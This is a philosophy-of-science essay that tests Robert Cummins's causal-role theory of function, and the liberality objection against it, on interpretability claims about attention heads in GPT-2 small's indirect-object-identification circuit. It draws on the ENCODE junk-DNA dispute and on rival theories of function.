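# Cummins's account of function and the liberality objection, applied to neural network components

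## What a function claim about a network component says

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, try to explain how a trained neural network produces its output by finding out what its parts do. Many of their results are claims about what a part is for. In one of the best-known examples, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Interpretability in the Wild* that three of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, have the job of copying the right name to the output. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". On their account, the three heads, which they named Name Mover Heads, put "Mary" there.

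A function claim assigns a function to a part of the network, such as an attention head. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about what such claims mean, mostly using hearts and kidneys as examples. The account closest to what interpretability researchers do comes from Robert Cummins, who held in 1975 that a part's function is what it does that helps explain a capacity of the system containing it. Critics object that almost anything a part does contributes to some capacity, so the account counts far too many things as functions (the liberality objection). How much this objection weakens a claim about an attention head depends on what the claim commits its author to, which is more than its short version suggests.

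### The parts of GPT-2 small

A language model works on tokens, which are words and pieces of words. At each position, the network computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities that each token comes next. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If "Mary" has a logit 1 higher than "John", the model gives "Mary" about 2.7 times the probability. The logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one, is therefore a convenient score. Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small on their task, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

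GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. What connects them is the residual stream, a list of 768 numbers that the network keeps for each token position. The list starts as a code for the token and its place in the text. Every head and every MLP block reads the current list, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. So the final list is a running sum:

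$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{\text{heads}} h_{i,j} + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} m_i$$

Here $h_{i,j}$ is the output of head $j$ in layer $i$, and $m_i$ is the output of the MLP block in that layer. After a rescaling step, a fixed matrix converts the final list into logits. Since the list is a sum, a researcher can take the term that head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) added and estimate how much it raised or lowered the logit of "Mary". Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare the stream to an addressable memory that heads read from and write to.

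MLP blocks work on one position at a time. Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions, which is why studies of tasks like name-copying concentrate on them. For the current position, a head computes weights that add up to 1 across that position and all earlier ones. It then writes a weighted average of information from those positions into the current position's stream. Researchers say that a head attends to a token when the weight on that token is high. The weights are easy to plot, but as Millière and Buckner point out, they are poor evidence about how information flows through the network, and many heads turn out to be dispensable for the performance under study. Researchers therefore have to interfere with a head to find out what it contributes.

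### Activation patching

Researchers usually interfere with a component through activation patching. They replace the component's activation (the numbers it outputs) with its activation on another input and measure how the network's output changes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs.

1. In the clean run, the network processes an ordinary prompt, the clean input, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves the activations.
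2. In the corrupted run, it processes an altered prompt, the corrupted input, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. In the patched run, it processes the corrupted input again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the saved one from the clean run.

If "Paris" comes back in the third run, the component carries something that matters to the difference between the two prompts. The researcher repeats this for every head and compares the results on some task metric, the number that scores the network's output. With logit difference (LD) as the metric, Zhang and Nanda normalize the effect so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery:

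$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the clean prompt gives 3.6, the corrupted one −3.6 and the patched run −1.8. The head's effect is then 1.8/7.2, or 0.25.

One can also patch from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions test different things. Patching from clean to corrupted tests whether the clean activation is enough to restore the behavior, while patching from corrupted to clean tests whether the network needs that activation to maintain it. A related intervention is ablation, which removes a component's information by setting its activation to zero, to an average, or to its value on another input. *Weight Patching* (2026) still uses the clean-and-corrupted procedure as its reference template.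 That procedure produces a number for a component, which does not yet establish the component's function.

### Indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues' task is indirect object identification (IOI). Each prompt introduces two names, then repeats one of them, the subject, as the giver of something. The correct continuation is the other name, the indirect object. They built the prompts from 15 templates, using both orders of the names. They drew the names from a list of 100 first names, and the places and objects from a list of 20 common words, all single tokens. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject 99.3% of the time, and the indirect object's average probability was 49%.

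*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) lists reasons the task is convenient: a single token determines whether the model is right, the prompts vary along controlled dimensions, and the model sometimes fails. It reports that GPT-2 small is about 80% accurate. The difference from 99.3% is probably due to scoring, since it is easier for the model to rank the right answer above "John" than above every other token in the vocabulary.

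The task can be done in three steps: find all the names so far, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that GPT-2 small does something close to this with a circuit of 26 attention heads, which they sort into seven classes. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that, by hypothesis, carries out a given behavior.

| Class | Heads | What they do, according to Wang and colleagues |
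|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the subject to the token right after its first mention |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the subject's second mention, attend to the first and write down its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same duplication by another route, using the Previous Token Heads |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Bring that signal to the end of the prompt and turn the Name Movers' attention away from the subject |
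| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Push down the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little at first, but take over name-moving after a knockout of the Name Movers |

The evidence behind the table is uneven, and it is strongest for the Name Movers. Wang and colleagues found them with path patching, a refinement of activation patching that changes only the direct route from one component to another. Patching the route from 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 to the logits caused a large drop in logit difference. On average, the Name Movers put 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. Wang and colleagues also tested what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name, regardless of where it actually attended in the IOI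 prompt. For all three heads, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all four S-Inhibition Heads with their outputs on a prompt in which the two names trade roles, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The evidence for the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads is less secure. Wang and colleagues write that they left out some checks on these heads for lack of time, and they call two of the induction heads and one of the duplicate token heads (0.10) "fuzzy" because their attention is also spread over other tokens.

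Wang and colleagues tested how much of the model's performance the 26 heads account for by running the circuit with the other attention heads ablated, setting each to its average over prompts built on the same template with three unrelated names. Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit run in this way reproduces the whole network's score, which here is the logit difference. The circuit fell 0.46 short of the network's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the logit difference. People often quote this figure, but it does not show that the 26 heads perform the task by themselves, because all the MLP blocks stayed in place. When Wang and colleagues knocked out every MLP block after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1. The heads therefore depend on other parts of the network, whose work the study did not set out to describe.

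Although GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, researchers still use the circuit, increasingly as a reference for checking other results. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still calls *Interpretability in the Wild* "the standard for manual tracing". *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, tests six automatic circuit-finding algorithms by comparing the heads they find with Wang and colleagues' classes, and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses the same groups of heads as its reference circuit. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) applies the task to two larger models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses the circuit because the assignment of heads to roles "was settled before this work began". What the original study settled depends on what it means for a head to have a role.

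### Cummins's account

Cummins (1975) begins *Functional Analysis* by claiming that almost everything philosophers had written about functions since Carl Hempel's 1959 essay assumed that the point of ascribing a function to something is to explain why it is there. On this assumption, "the function of the heart is to circulate the blood" explains why vertebrates have hearts.

Cummins thinks a thing's function cannot explain why the thing is there. If an animal's blood circulates, one can deduce that something circulates it, but not that a heart does, because an artificial pump would serve as well. Adding the premise that blood circulates only where there is a heart makes the deduction valid, but that premise is false. Even a sound deduction would not be enough to explain why the heart is there. One can work out a building's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't make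 the building that high. Similarly, the heart's pumping did not put the heart there.

Artifacts are the exception. The upright of a sundial is there because somebody believed it would cast a shadow on the dial. But suppose the upright is a piece of stone that fell on a mosaic when an ancient building collapsed, and local people have used it to tell the time ever since. The stone has the same function, but that doesn't explain how it got there.

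On Cummins's view, a function explains a capacity of the containing system. A capacity can be explained by bringing it under a general law, as when we say that some objects rise in water because they weigh less than the water they displace. It can also be explained by breaking it down into simpler capacities and showing how they combine, which Cummins calls the analytical strategy. His model is an assembly line, which can produce its product because each worker or machine can do one limited task and the tasks follow a certain order. A worker can do many things, such as whistle or lift crates, and his function on the line is whichever of these helps explain how the line makes its product. If the line makes two products, something he does may be his function with respect to one but irrelevant to the other.

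Functions are then the simpler capacities that such an explanation cites. Cummins's definition, lightly reworded, runs as follows. The function of $x$ in $s$ is to $\varphi$, relative to an analytical account $A$ of $s$'s capacity to $\psi$, just in case

- $x$ is capable of $\varphi$-ing in $s$, and
- $A$ explains $s$'s capacity to $\psi$ appropriately and adequately, and does so partly by citing $x$'s capacity to $\varphi$.

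This is the causal-role sense of "function", which is the sense used below unless stated otherwise. An analytical account explains a capacity as the organized exercise of simpler capacities of a system's parts. The containing capacity is the capacity to $\psi$ that the function claim is meant to help explain.

In everyday speech, nobody states the last two items. "The heart functions as a pump" sounds true without qualification, but Cummins attributes this to everyone already having in mind the circulatory system's capacity to carry food, oxygen and waste. If the capacity in the background is instead the production of the body's throbbing "circulatory noise", the heart begins to look like a noise-maker, which is the example around which the liberality objection grew. The definition also doesn't require the containing capacity to benefit its owner. Cummins remarks that if flying stopped helping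 pigeons to survive, people would still say that a function of their wings is to enable them to fly.

### The definition applied to the Name Mover Heads

| Slot | The name-copying claim | In a typical paper |
|---|---|---|
| Part, $x$ | Head 9.9 (also 9.6 and 10.0), at the last position of the prompt | Stated |
| Activity, $\varphi$ | Copying the name it attends to into the output | Stated, often only as a label |
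| System, $s$ | GPT-2 small, with the weights that OpenAI released | Stated |
| Containing capacity, $\psi$ | Completing IOI prompts with the indirect object rather than the subject | Reduced to the name of a task |
| Analytical account, $A$ | The three steps, the heads that carry out each step, and the connections between them | Left to a diagram or a citation, or missing |

Filling in the slots corrects the popular claim that these heads copy the right name. The activity that Wang and colleagues established is copying whatever name the head attends to. When they fed the model the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs from the prompt with reversed roles, the Name Movers attended to "John" and copied it, working exactly as before. The whole circuit is responsible for the name being the right one, so that belongs under $\psi$.

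The system slot restricts a function claim to the network it names. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-2 small with five models of the same size that Stanford researchers trained with a single recipe and different random seeds. By the paper's criterion, the smallest set of heads sufficient for IOI has three members in OpenAI's model and two in each of the others. Head 9.9 in any of those five models is a different component from head 9.9 in OpenAI's model, although it has the same address.

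Most of the looseness in a function claim comes from how the containing capacity is described. The 26 heads help to explain a preference for one name over another, measured in logits, on 15 templates. This is narrower than the linguistic competence that the term "indirect object identification" suggests. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeats the indirect object's name ("Mary had a good day"), the model chose the subject 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. People have no trouble with such a sentence. Anyone who reads the claim as being about indirect objects in English has substituted a different $\psi$, which the evidence doesn't cover. The task metric and the corrupted inputs narrow $\psi$ further, but papers usually describe them in the methods section, far from the sentence that ascribes the function.

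Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, draw on the philosophy of mechanisms to argue that the search for a mechanism typically begins with identifying the phenomenon to be explained, and that there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts independent of an explanatory purpose. In Cummins's terms, a researcher has to settle which capacity $\psi$ to explain before asking which components $x$ matter.

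Wang and colleagues supply an account $A$, and it is better than most. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* describes two stages that Cummins distinguished in his later work: analyzing the capacity into simpler ones, and showing that actual structures realize them. Wang and colleagues' three steps are the first stage, and their assignment of heads to steps is the second. A sweep of patching experiments that ends in a heat map of "important" heads completes neither stage. It has an $x$, a metric and an effect size, but by Cummins's definition it does not yet ascribe a function to anything, however large the effect.

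The missing slots matter most when two studies describe the same component. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads in the original sense. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, they attend to the token that followed the current one earlier and raise its logit, which helps the model continue the pattern. Wang and colleagues report that in the IOI circuit the same heads "perform a different function", because their output signals where the subject first appeared. The two claims are compatible once $\psi$ is filled in. The heads have one function relative to an account of how the model continues repeated sequences and another relative to an account of how it completes IOI prompts, like the worker whose line makes two products. The claim "5.5 is an induction head" is therefore incomplete on its own.

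Cummins's critics in the philosophy of biology prefer another sense of "function". A selected-effect function is the effect for which a part was selected, and which therefore explains why the part is there. (Cummins himself uses the phrase "selected-effects theory" for something broader.) Neander defends this view for biological traits in *Functions as Selected Effects*, with natural selection as the selecting process. Garson gives the example of zebra stripes, which deter biting flies. Calling that their function offers an explanation of why zebras have stripes. This restores the assumption Cummins rejected, that a part's function explains why the part is there. He argued that selection can eliminate organisms built to a bad plan but doesn't create the plan. The reply is that explaining why striped zebras are the ones still around seems explanation enough. A selected-effect function is a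 fact about history, as Garson emphasizes in *Functions and Populations*, and it allows for malfunction, since a part can fail to do what its predecessors were selected for doing. For networks, training would have to be the selecting process. Wang and colleagues come close to this sense when they speculate that the Negative Name Movers might help the model "hedge" and so avoid a high loss when it is wrong. That remark can mean that these heads contribute to the model's capacity to keep its loss low, which is a causal-role claim with a new $\psi$, or that training kept the heads because they lowered the loss. Patching the finished network could support the first reading, but the second is a claim about how the network came to be as it is, so it needs evidence from training.

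## The objection that every causal contribution becomes a function

Critics think that causal-role claims, which need no evidence about a part's history, are too easy to make. Some philosophers call this liberality objection the promiscuity or overbreadth objection.

The objection's main premise comes from Cummins himself. Hempel and Ernest Nagel had identified a part's function with those of its effects that help the containing system maintain some special condition or perform some special activity. Cummins replied that they needed a principled way to pick out the special conditions and activities, because whatever effect one names, something about the system will depend on it. The heart's beating keeps the circulatory system from being entirely quiet, and the appendix keeps people vulnerable to appendicitis. But Cummins's own definition doesn't limit which capacities of the containing system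 count, beyond requiring a good explanation of them, so his critics could use the same observation to argue that his account makes every causal contribution a function.

1. Anything with parts that affect one another can serve as a containing system.
2. For almost any effect of a part, the containing system has some capacity to which that effect contributes.
3. Any capacity of the system is open to analysis, and an account that traces it to effects of the parts explains it "appropriately and adequately", as Cummins's definition requires.
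4. So almost every effect of almost every part is a function of that part, relative to some analytical account.
5. Scientists distinguish a part's functions from its other effects, and most effects are not functions.
6. So Cummins's definition does not capture what scientists mean by "function".

### Three versions of the objection

The best-known version uses heart sounds. The heart makes a thumping noise that doctors can listen to, and one can explain that noise in Cummins's way, yet biologists don't call making it a function of the heart. Hempel had already used heart sounds in 1959 to show that "function" cannot simply mean "effect". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the version aimed at Cummins to Ruth Millikan's 1989 paper *An Ambiguity in the Notion of Function*. Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, make the same complaint about neurons, which transmit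 signals and also give off heat. The trouble in these cases is that the body part gets too many functions, because under premise 2 there is a capacity for every effect. Nobody doubts that the body is a proper system or that the part has a function in it.

Counting only capacities that contribute to health does not answer the objection, because some effects contribute to health without being functions. Cummins cites Frankfurt and Poole, who pointed out that heart sounds contribute to health because doctors use them in diagnosis. He adds that adrenaline speeds up metabolism and so helps overweight people lose harmful fat, which is not a function of adrenaline either.

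Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, gives a different kind of example, in which a bit of dirt stuck in a pipe acts as a one-way valve and so helps explain how the pipe controls the flow of liquid. The capacity itself is unobjectionable, since real valves in veins and pumps have the function of helping to control flow. The mistake seems to be treating a dirty pipe as the sort of thing whose parts have functions at all, so this version of the objection depends on premise 1, which allows any system. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) contains a similar example. Clouds function as rain producers in the water cycle, which helps explain how the soil stays moist enough for plants. Millikan writes that in another sense of the word, clouds have no function, because they have no purpose.

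Cummins raised the remaining version of the objection against his own account, as example 10 in his paper. Each part of the circulatory system makes its own sound, and together these make up the "circulatory noise" characteristic of mammals. The heartbeat gives the noise its throb, and because the heart can beat at different rates, the noise can have different tempos. The system is presumably real and the heart presumably does contribute to the capacity, so the only thing left to question is premise 3, which concerns whether the capacity deserves this kind of explanation.

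Cummins allows in a footnote that, relative to some analytical explanation, it may be true that the heart's function is to produce a throbbing sound. But he denies that an analysis as trivial as this one should support the claim, since it explains a noisy whole by its noise-making parts and so has hardly anything to explain. He thinks that triviality comes in degrees, so his criterion is a matter of degree rather than a strict rule.

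Premise 3 also matters to the other two versions. Heart sounds have a function only if they contribute to some capacity that is fit for analysis. The Internet Encyclopedia applies Cummins's standard to the dirt too, noting that blocking a flow is neither much simpler than controlling it nor very different in kind. Someone who rejects premise 3 can therefore accept that systems and capacities are everywhere and still resist the conclusion. Refusing to count dirty pipes as systems, by contrast, does not address the version about heart sounds.

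Garson (2016), in *Functions and Causal Roles*, divides the problem differently, into non-functional traits and dysfunctional ones. Heart sounds are non-functional but harmless. Griffiths gives an example of the dysfunctional kind. The human body has the capacity to die of an infestation of liver flukes, which are parasitic worms, and relative to that capacity, a function of the liver is to accommodate flukes. The definition therefore counts as a function something that a doctor would want to prevent.

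Neither Griffiths nor Millikan offers these examples as a refutation. Griffiths uses his to separate Cummins's functions from what he and Millikan call proper functions, which help explain why a part is there. In the later paper *Biofunctions* (2002), Millikan calls Cummins's sense "equally legitimate" and thinks it pointless to argue over which analysis of the word is the correct one. Both would accept line 4 but would not go on to line 6, because they think scientists use "function" in more than one sense.

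Line 5 also doesn't follow from line 4, because line 4 is about functions relative to some account, while line 5 is about functions without qualification. No biologist is contradicted by the claim that the heart functions as a noise-maker relative to an account of circulatory noise. A weaker objection still applies: causal-role claims are true but uninformative, since learning that an effect is a function relative to some account tells us almost nothing about the part. This weaker objection is the one that matters for judging a claim about an attention head.

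### The ENCODE dispute

Geneticists argued publicly about this objection in 2012 and 2013. ENCODE, the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements, is an international project to catalogue the working parts of the human genome. In *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* (2012), the ENCODE Project Consortium reported that it could assign biochemical functions to 80% of the genome. The press took this to refute the view that most of the genome is "junk DNA" that does nothing useful.

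The figure follows from the criterion. The consortium counted a stretch of DNA as a functional element if it encodes a defined product, such as a protein, or displays a reproducible biochemical signature, such as a protein binding to it. It drew on 1,640 data sets from 147 cell types, and one signature in one cell type was enough. The consortium's own breakdown shows how much the answer depends on which signature one asks for. (The categories overlap.)

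| What the DNA does or displays | Share of the genome |
|---|---|
| At least one ENCODE element of any kind | 80.4% |
| Cells copy it into RNA | 62% |
| It carries enriched chemical marks on histones, the proteins around which DNA winds | 56.1% |
| It lies in open chromatin, where proteins can reach it | 15.2% |
| Transcription factors, which regulate genes, bind to it | 8.1% |
| It codes for protein | 1.2% |

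Graur, Zheng and colleagues (2013) replied in *On the Immortality of Television Sets*. By the estimates they used, natural selection conserves less than 10% of the genome. If 80% is functional, then at least 70% has functions that selection does not conserve. Mutations should have destroyed such functions long ago, unless no mutation can harm them. They blamed the 80% figure on the causal-role sense of "function". In that sense, they wrote, the heart's functions would include adding 300 grams to the body's weight.

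W. Ford Doolittle (2013), in *Is Junk DNA Bunk?*, proposed running the same survey on a pufferfish, whose genome is about an eighth the size of ours, and on a lungfish, whose genome is many times larger than ours. If the number of "functional elements" grew with the size of the genome, the criterion would probably be counting DNA that does nothing for the organism, since it would be hard to believe that a lungfish needs so many more functional elements than a person does. In the same year, the computational biologist Sean Eddy suggested a more direct control, the Random Genome Project, in which researchers would put randomly generated DNA into human cells and measure how much of it shows biochemical activity. He expected that a good deal of it would.

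Germain, Ratti and Boem give the best defense of ENCODE in *Junk or Functional DNA?* (2014). They take the 80% claim to mean that this much of the genome engages in relevant biochemical activities and very likely has a causal role in something that matters to biomedical research. They also argue that evolutionary accounts of function presuppose causal roles, since selection can favor a part only for something the part does. Griffiths argued similarly in 1993, defining a trait's proper functions as those it has in a Cummins-style analysis of its ancestors' fitness. Causal roles also matter in medicine, where an oncologist cares about a stretch of DNA that helps tumors grow whether or not selection ever favored it.

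I think Germain and colleagues are right about the sense of "function" but give the evidence too much weight. A signature shows that something happens at a stretch of DNA, and Eddy's random sequences would presumably have signatures too. "Very likely to have a causal role" is a prediction about what later experiments will find.

The dispute is also less damaging to Cummins than Graur and colleagues supposed, because the consortium didn't use his criterion. Its criterion requires a part and an activity, but not a containing capacity or an account that explains that capacity. Finding a protein bound to a stretch of DNA doesn't yet show which capacity of the cell the binding helps to explain. So by Cummins's definition, the consortium had not yet assigned a function to most of the 80%. Newspaper readers supplied the missing capacity themselves, and naturally assumed it was keeping a human being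 alive and well.

### The objection applied to neural networks

In biology, premise 2 is a plausible generalization. In a transformer such as GPT-2 small, it is close to a matter of arithmetic. Because every head and MLP block adds a term to the final list of numbers, each has a direct effect on the logit difference between any two tokens $a$ and $b$:

$$\Delta_{ab} = \frac{(u_a - u_b)\cdot h}{\sigma}$$

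Here $h$ is the component's output, $\sigma$ is the number by which the rescaling step divides the list, and $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the weights that turn the list into the logits of $a$ and $b$ (with the fixed constants of the rescaling step folded in). The effect is zero only if $h$ is exactly perpendicular to $u_a - u_b$, and there is no reason to expect that in a space of 768 dimensions. The component also has indirect effects, because it changes the input to later layers.

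GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, which makes about 1.26 billion pairs, so on a single prompt one head raises or lowers roughly 1.26 billion logit differences. If it lowers the difference for a pair, the researcher can swap $a$ and $b$ and ask about the opposite preference. Most of these effects are tiny. A head that adds 0.01 to a logit difference changes the odds by only 1%, and researchers usually set a threshold that excludes effects of that size. But premise 2 doesn't require an effect to be large. If the network prefers "Mary" by 3.56, it has the capacity to prefer "Mary" by more than 3.55, and it can lose that capacity without a head that adds 0.01.

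Large effects don't guarantee sensible claims either. Consider two claims about the IOI circuit.

- *A function of head 9.9 is to keep GPT-2 small from writing that John gave a drink to Tuesday.* Head 9.9, a Name Mover, copies "Mary" to the output and so, almost certainly, raises "Mary" relative to "Tuesday". It therefore helps explain the network's capacity to prefer the one to the other.
- *A function of head 10.7 is to help GPT-2 small get the name wrong.* Head 10.7, a Negative Name Mover, typically pushes down the right name on these prompts. The network occasionally prefers the wrong name, so it has a capacity to fail, and head 10.7 contributes to it.

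The claim about Tuesday resembles the example of heart sounds, and the claim about errors resembles the example of the liver and its flukes. The Tuesday claim is awkward because it is so close to the original claim. Wang and colleagues also chose a $b$ when they scored the heads by the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". If "Tuesday" replaces "John", the algebra is the same, and head 9.9 may well have a large effect on both scores. But to prefer "Mary" over "John", the network has to tell the two people in the sentence apart, which takes several kinds of heads working in order, whereas almost anything that promotes names will put "Mary" ahead of "Tuesday". That is a reason to prefer the original claim, but it concerns what needs explaining, and the patching result doesn't supply it.

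The liberality objection also applies to neural networks. Before training, the weights of GPT-2 small are random numbers. The untrained network still slightly prefers one name to the other on most prompts, and by the same formula its heads contribute to that preference. Patching them would give effect sizes, and normalizing these by the total difference between the clean and corrupted runs could make some look substantial. Yet nobody would conclude that the random heads have functions. The untrained network serves as the same kind of control as Eddy's random DNA. If a method finds as much "function" in it as in the trained network, the method shows only that networks have parts that affect their output.

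In a study of a trained network, premise 1 is seldom disputed, because the researcher has named the system and can point to its weights. But Millikan argues in *Biofunctions* that no chunk of matter determines which system it is for the purposes of a Cummins-style analysis. To analyze a washing machine, one must first say whether the capacity to be explained is producing clean clothes, rattling the dishes in the cupboard or warming the room. One must then say which conditions count. The machine might produce clean clothes because the floor under it shook in just the right way, but an analysis of how it washes will usually leave that out. Finally, one must say which inputs count. Hot water poured in from a bucket is not an intended input for a modern machine, although it was for one from the 1920s. The same object can therefore exemplify many systems, even many with the same output capacity.

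The choice of which conditions an analysis covers can change a component's functions, even when the weights, task and metric stay the same. In GPT-2 small, the Backup Name Mover Heads take over when an experimenter knocks out the Name Movers. If the analysis covers only the intact network, standing in for missing heads is not part of what it explains, just as the repairman is not part of Millikan's washing machine. If the analysis also covers damaged networks, as the name "Backup Name Mover" presupposes, standing in is an important function of these heads.

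A researcher cannot rebut the charge of liberality by pointing to a large and repeatable effect. The effect shows that an attention head contributes to some capacity under some conditions, but whether that contribution is worth calling a function depends on why the researcher chose to explain that capacity, with those inputs and conditions.

### Liberality in rival theories

Defenders of Cummins can answer that rival accounts also count too many things as functions. Larry Wright (1973), in *Functions*, proposed that the function of X is Z when Z is a consequence of X's being there and X is there because it does Z. The heart is there because it pumps blood, not because it thumps, so thumping is not its function. Christopher Boorse (1976) gave a counterexample in *Wright on Functions*. A scientist connects a laser to a supply of chlorine gas with a rubber hose. The hose springs a leak, and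 the gas knocks him unconscious before he can mend it. The leak releases the gas, and it is still there because the gas stopped him from repairing it, so by Wright's definition the leak has the function of releasing the gas.

Later theories avoid this problem. Millikan requires that an item with a proper function be, roughly, a copy of earlier items whose effects helped their lineage to survive, and the leak isn't a copy of anything. But she notes that this rough description still fits every stage of any cyclical process, so she adds that the trait must have won out over actual competitors. Griffiths's version of the selected-effects theory faces a different problem because it lets a trait's function lie outside the body, as with the galls that wasps cause to grow on oak trees. Neander pointed out to him that the food in an animal's possession then has the function of feeding the animal.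 He accepts this because he thinks the selection explanation behind it is sound.

A third family of theories, organizational theories, explains function without appeal to ancestry. On these views, a part gets its function by contributing to a complex, organized system and thereby to its own persistence. The heart, for example, circulates the blood that keeps the body alive, and the body in turn keeps the heart alive. Garson argues in *Against Organizational Functions* (2017) that these theories also face a serious liberality objection, and that three attempts by their supporters to avoid it fail.

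These cases help Cummins against line 6 of the argument. If a few unwelcome functions were enough to refute a theory, hardly any theory would survive, and the critics would have nothing better to offer scientists. The cases help him much less against the charge that his functions are too easy to ascribe. Boorse had to devise an ingenious accident to produce a counterexample to Wright, and a further condition on the part's history rules it out. A counterexample to Cummins requires only picking an effect, because, by premise 2, there is a capacity to go with it. Cummins also lets the person making the claim choose the capacity, whereas the extra conditions in Millikan's theory concern past events, which that person cannot change.

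Switching to selected-effect functions would not solve this problem for interpretability researchers, though. Training adjusts almost every weight in a network according to how a small change in that weight would affect the loss, the error score that training is designed to reduce. If that counts as selection, nearly every component has its present form because of some effect it had on the loss, and the researcher still has to say which of those effects are the component's functions.

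## Restrictions proposed to keep the account from being too liberal

Philosophers sympathetic to Cummins's account have mostly tried to repair it by adding a condition that an effect must meet to count as a function. The conditions concern how the containing system is organized, what its goals are, how its parts came to be there, or who is studying it. The easiest way to see what each condition excludes is to apply them all to the same claims. The four claims below each specify a containing capacity.

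- *Copying.* Head 9.9 copies the name it attends to, and so helps GPT-2 small complete IOI prompts with the right name.
- *Length.* An attention head makes the residual vector longer, and so helps the network have large activations.
- *Suppression.* Head 10.7 lowers the logit of the right name, and so helps the network get some IOI prompts wrong.
- *Heat.* Running an attention head warms the chip, and so helps the hardware run hot.

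The length claim needs some explanation. The residual stream at a given position is a vector $x$, to which a head adds another vector $h$. The squared length of the result is

$$|x+h|^2 = |x|^2 + 2\,x\cdot h + |h|^2$$

The head therefore makes the vector longer unless $h$ points against $x$ strongly enough for the middle term to cancel the last one. If the two vectors are unrelated, the head is more likely to lengthen $x$ than to shorten it. For example, if $x$ has length 100 and $h$ is perpendicular to it with length 10, the new length is about 100.5.

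Most people would want the copying claim to pass a test and the claims about length and heat to fail it. It is less clear whether the suppression claim should pass.

### Cummins's three measures

Cummins has a test of his own. He holds that an analytical account is interesting roughly in proportion to

1. how much less sophisticated the parts' capacities are than the capacity they explain,
2. how different in type they are from it, and
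3. how complex an organization the account attributes to the system.

The measures go together because the more the capacities of the parts differ from the capacity of the whole, the more organization it takes to produce one from the other. Cummins has computers in mind, where storing ones and zeros is nothing like solving a logic problem, and the program supplies the organization needed to get from one to the other. He finds it plausible that a person and a machine might solve a problem in substantially the same way, but not that a bell and a synthesizer make similar sounds in the same way, since a bell has almost no organization. Physical laws explain the bell well enough without reference to functions.

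In *Function Without Purpose*, Amundson and Lauder (1994) apply the measures to two imaginary jaws. In the simple jaw, a muscle forces two bones together and crushes whatever lies between them, so what the muscle does is hardly simpler than what the jaw does. The complex jaw has many elements and crushes food with a rolling, grinding motion. Its muscle is much weaker than the crushing force, and at a particular point in the cycle it moves one bone into position to support one direction of the motion. The muscle contracts in both jaws, but calling contraction its function tells us much only in the complex jaw.

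The copying claim passes if the head's activity is copying whichever name it attends to. If the activity were copying the *right* name, the head would do nearly everything the network does, and the account would be about as trivial as the one of circulatory noise. Copying an attended name is much simpler, so the account still has to explain what other heads contribute.

The heat claim fails because it explains a chip's heat by the heat its parts give off, and the length claim fails for the same reason. The suppression claim passes because lowering the logit of an attended name is as simple as raising it, and something earlier in the network has to direct head 10.7 to the right name.

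Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, complains that Cummins doesn't say what "less sophisticated" and "different in type" mean. He regards these measures as symptoms of an interesting explanation that don't show what makes it interesting. Garson's objection in *The Functional Sense of Mechanism* (2013) seems more damaging. Measures of complexity might explain why a dropped vase doesn't have the function of falling to the ground, but they can't explain why the neural tube, from which an embryo's brain and spinal cord develop, doesn't have the function of producing anencephaly, a fatal defect in which much of the brain never forms. A process can be as intricate when it goes wrong as when it goes right, which is also why these measures don't rule out the suppression claim.

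Cummins's concession that triviality comes in degrees doesn't help with the neural tube, because neither outcome is trivial to explain.

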